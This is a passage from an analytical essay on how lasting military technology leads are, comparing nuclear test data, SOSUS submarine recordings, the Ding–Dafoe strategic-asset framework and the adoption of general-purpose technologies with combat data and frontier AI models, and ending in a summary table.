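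A test ban protects this lead by stopping rivals from collecting their own data. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. Russia, the United States and China all say they observe a moratorium, and they have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force. If China alone resumed testing at ten explosions a year, it would need 98 years to reach the American total.

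It would benefit much sooner than that. As a rough analogy, apply the power law for training data with a = 0.3. Ten more tests each would cut China's error by

1 − (55/45)^(−0.3) ≈ 5.8 per cent,

and America's by 0.3 per cent. Warhead design is not a detector that learns from examples, so the exact figures mean little, but the side with less data does usually gain more from each new test.

This became a practical question on 30 October 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later, his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026, however, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said Washington was ready to conduct low-yield tests to match secret Chinese and Russian ones (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield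 nuclear tests*). He was still defending preparations for explosive testing in August (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that Russia has promised to test if the United States does, and that China denies testing in secret.

How much a country could learn from its tests depends on their size. The Hoover Institution draws on a 2012 report by the US National Research Council, whose findings were approximately as follows.

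| Size of test | What it could teach |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2 kg of TNT | Some help to Russia in maintaining its weapons, little to the United States |
| 1 to 100 tons | Partial checks of design software, modernised arsenals, low-yield weapons |
| Several tests of multiple kilotons | New types of strategic weapon, outside the range of past tests |

The American accusation against China rests mainly on a small seismic event on 22 June 2020. Yeaw put the explosion at ten tons, or more if China had muffled it. The head of the organisation that runs the monitoring network said its data were too weak to identify the cause. Setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity can weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70, so a muffled test could have been as large as 700 tons. A test of that size would be much more useful than a ten-ton test, but smaller than those needed for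 a new type of strategic weapon.

The United States is trying to make nuclear tests harder to hide. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to improve the detection of muffled explosions. Washington is also pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

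Opponents of new American nuclear tests argue that testing would waste the United States' lead in nuclear knowledge. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expect other countries to test too and catch up. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the harms would outweigh the benefits even if China and Russia are cheating with very small tests, because such tests probably don't help them build more effective weapons.

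The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, takes the opposite view. It argues that the halt in 1992 stopped American warheads from improving, while China improved its own dramatically with large tests until 1996 and small secret ones afterwards. If so, the moratorium has protected the American archive of test data but held back American warheads. But China carried out only seven announced tests from 1993 to 1996. If they account for much of its improvement, a few well-chosen tests can be very valuable to a country that is behind, which is a reason for the leader to keep the ban. The argument for American testing is stronger if China is secretly testing on a useful scale, because the ban would then restrain only the United States.

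I think the opponents have the better case on the public evidence. But it matters more for the dominance argument that the lead has brought the United States little power. The United States has conducted 23 times as many nuclear tests as China, and the data give it confidence in its warheads without new explosions. The data do not let it disarm or coerce China, because 45 tests were enough for China to build warheads that can destroy a city.

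No equivalent ban could protect a lead in combat data. A ceasefire in Ukraine would stop both armies from recording new combat footage, but the footage they already have would still become outdated.

### Libraries of submarine noise

In the 1950s the US Navy began laying lines of underwater microphones on the ocean floor, in a network called the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). A submarine's machinery produces steady tones. A propeller with five blades that turns twice a second, for example, makes a tone of

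5 × 2 = 10 hertz,

and pumps and generators add tones of their own. Analysts compared each new recording with a library of earlier ones, many of them from American and British submarines that had followed Soviet ones at sea. They could often tell the class of a submarine from its tones, and sometimes identify the individual vessel. In today's terms the library was labelled data, and the analysts did the work of the classifier.

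The Soviet Union could not easily build a similar system of undersea microphones, even if it knew how. The microphones needed cables to shore, and the United States had stations in places such as Bermuda, Barbados and Iceland. The Soviet Union had no comparable allies around the Atlantic. Collecting the data depended on access to the right locations, much as it does at the Ukrainian front today.

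Secrecy also protected the advantage, until John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, began selling secrets to Moscow in the late 1960s. His spy ring is widely thought to have helped the Soviet navy understand how easily the Americans were tracking its submarines. Gilli and Gilli report that the ring also supplied information about how the Americans made their quiet propellers, but that Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make such propellers. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union got better machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, with control systems from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, in breach of Western export controls.

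Quieter submarines shrink the area that a microphone can cover. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity at distance r is

I = P / (4πr²),

where P is the power of the source. A submarine that is 20 decibels quieter emits a hundredth of the power, so the microphone picks it up at only a tenth of the distance and covers a hundredth of the area. In deep water, where layers of the sea can trap sound and carry it a long way, the range can fall even more.

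By the mid-1980s the newest Soviet submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones. The US Navy's library of recordings still described the older boats correctly, but it could not help detect a submarine whose tones were too faint to hear. The Navy also had to record every new class before analysts could recognise it. The Navy's advantage still lasted roughly 25 years, far longer than any paint scheme for trucks, because a navy needs years to design and build a quieter submarine.

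The Soviet navy also reduced the value of the library without making its submarines quieter. Missiles with a range of about 8,000 kilometres entered service in the 1970s, allowing Soviet submarines to threaten American cities from protected seas near home without sailing past the microphones. The United States had gained early warning of patrols and a better chance of sinking missile submarines in a war, but as far as the public record shows, it never gained enough confidence to attack first.

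### What makes an asset strategic

Ding and Dafoe offer a test for deciding which technologies deserve the attention of a country's leaders:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation.

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm to people other than those making the decision, so a company or a military branch may invest too little. Nationalisation is the extent to which the effect stays within one country rather than also reaching its rivals.

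Because the test multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores close to zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they need no special attention from the government. Basic medical research has large externalities, but rivals benefit from it too. A model that anyone can download might score 0.9 for importance, 0.8 for externality and 0.1 for nationalisation, a product of about 0.07.

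Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality. Some assets, such as stealth fighters, are cumulative, meaning that experience or scale makes it hard for newcomers to enter. Infrastructure assets, such as railways, improve many activities at once. The third kind creates dependence on a few suppliers. Germany, for example, imported the nitrates for its explosives from Chile until the British blockade cut them off during the First World War.

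Radar in the 1930s was infrastructure of this sort. Germany had more advanced sets at first, but its navy didn't share its radar work with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected approaching British bombers, but nobody sent fighters to meet them. The Pentagon had a similar problem with software in the 1980s, when its weapons used some 400 programming languages and variants. It tried to impose a single language, but the Air Force didn't send anyone to a conference on common standards.

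Combat data fit this description well. A drone crew gains little from saving and labelling its footage, while other crews and developers could gain a lot, so a ministry has to organise the work. On this view, Hegseth is right to order the release of "stranded" data whether or not America's records are unique. Frontier models are different because companies already invest enormous sums in them. With these models, the government has more reason to worry about theft and dependence on a supplier.

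Ding and Dafoe expected a military lead in AI to be hard to keep in image recognition for reconnaissance, which builds on open civilian research, and easier to keep in complex weapons that use AI as one component. The evidence from Ukraine is mostly consistent with this, since both the Russian and Ukrainian armies have vision models for drones. But their framework is meant to identify where a government should intervene, and they say their main case study, of American rivalry with Japan, illustrates the framework without proving it.

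### Inventing first or adopting widely

Ding went further in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries have gained more from spreading general-purpose technologies (those that many industries can use, such as electricity and computers) through their whole economy than from inventing them or dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically. He credits the American lead to the wide use of machine tools and the country's many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, while the United States put computers to wider use.

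Adopting a new technology takes a long time because other things have to change first. In *Engines of Power* (2021), which uses electricity as a comparison for AI in armed forces, Ding and Dafoe note that electric power spread through manufacturing only with the help of later inventions such as the steam turbine. Factory owners also had to rearrange their buildings. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about another twenty years to reach half.

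Wider adoption can outweigh a better model. Suppose the leader's model makes a unit 30 per cent more effective and the rival's makes a unit 20 per cent more effective. If the leader uses its model in a fifth of its units and the rival in three fifths, the average gain across all units is 6 per cent for the leader and 12 per cent for the rival.

Ding's cases are about economic growth over decades, and a war may not last that long. Some inventions also matter without being widely adopted. In 1946, a few crews could have dropped every atomic bomb the United States had, and a small team could use a model to break into a rival's networks. His argument fits intelligence analysis, logistics and drones better than a codebreaking algorithm.

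AI may also spread much faster than electricity did, because people can use it on computers and phones they already own. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release. But using AI well is harder than getting access to it. Before the Minab strike, for example, the US military had a fast targeting system, yet an analyst's correction never reached its target database.

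Faster progress can also make adoption more important. Assume that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.6 months, that a rival's best models are 7.2 months behind, and that the leader needs 24 months to field a new model while the rival needs six. The leader's troops then use models 24 months behind the frontier, and the rival's troops use models 13.2 months behind it. The rival's fielded models can handle tasks

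2^(10.8/3.6) = 8

times as long, even though the leader has the better laboratories.

The strongest reply to Ding is that AI might do much of the adoption itself. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, but a good enough model could connect an organization's databases, rewrite its old software and teach its staff. It might also improve its own successors. None of the earlier technologies could do these things, so their history cannot rule this out. People would still have to give the model access to secret networks, and factories would have to build the drones it designed. Those steps could keep adoption slow in armies even if it became very fast in offices.

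### The cases side by side

Combat data most resemble the submarine recordings. Both depend on access to the right place, and both lose value when the enemy changes its equipment, although trucks change much faster than submarines. Combat data are least like nuclear test data, which keep their value for decades. Frontier models are more like the dreadnought, since each new one makes its maker's older models obsolete and rivals soon build something similar. In this comparison, computing power corresponds to Britain's shipyards. The times in the table are approximate, and those in the last two rows describe the situation in late 2026.

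| Case | What was scarce | Could rivals see or copy it? | Time to catch up | What the leader gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts, from 1906 | Shipyards and money | Yes, once the first ship appeared | 3–5 years | Control of the sea, mostly through numbers |
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Enriched uranium, plutonium and working designs | Yes, with help from spies | 4 years | Perhaps some deterrence, little coercion |
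| Stealth aircraft | Tacit knowledge and very precise manufacturing | Stolen plans were not enough | 34 years to a first Chinese aircraft | Dominance in the air over weaker states |
| Precision weapons | Guidance technology | Yes, and many countries did | Decades, but sooner than stealth | Dominance in the air over weaker states |
| Nuclear test data | Results of real explosions | Rivals need tests of their own, and small ones are hard to detect | China is still far behind | Confidence in its warheads, no power to disarm China |
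| Submarine recordings | Listening posts and recordings | Hard to copy, but spies exposed the tracking | About 25 years, through quieter submarines | Early warning and better tracking |
| Combat data | Access to a war, and labelling | Thieves can copy files, and Russia records its own | No clear gap between Russia and Ukraine; China has no recent war to record | Better detection and something to bargain with |
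| Frontier models | Computing power and skilled researchers | Yes, by download, distillation or theft | About 4–9 months | Faster staff work and an edge in finding software flaws |
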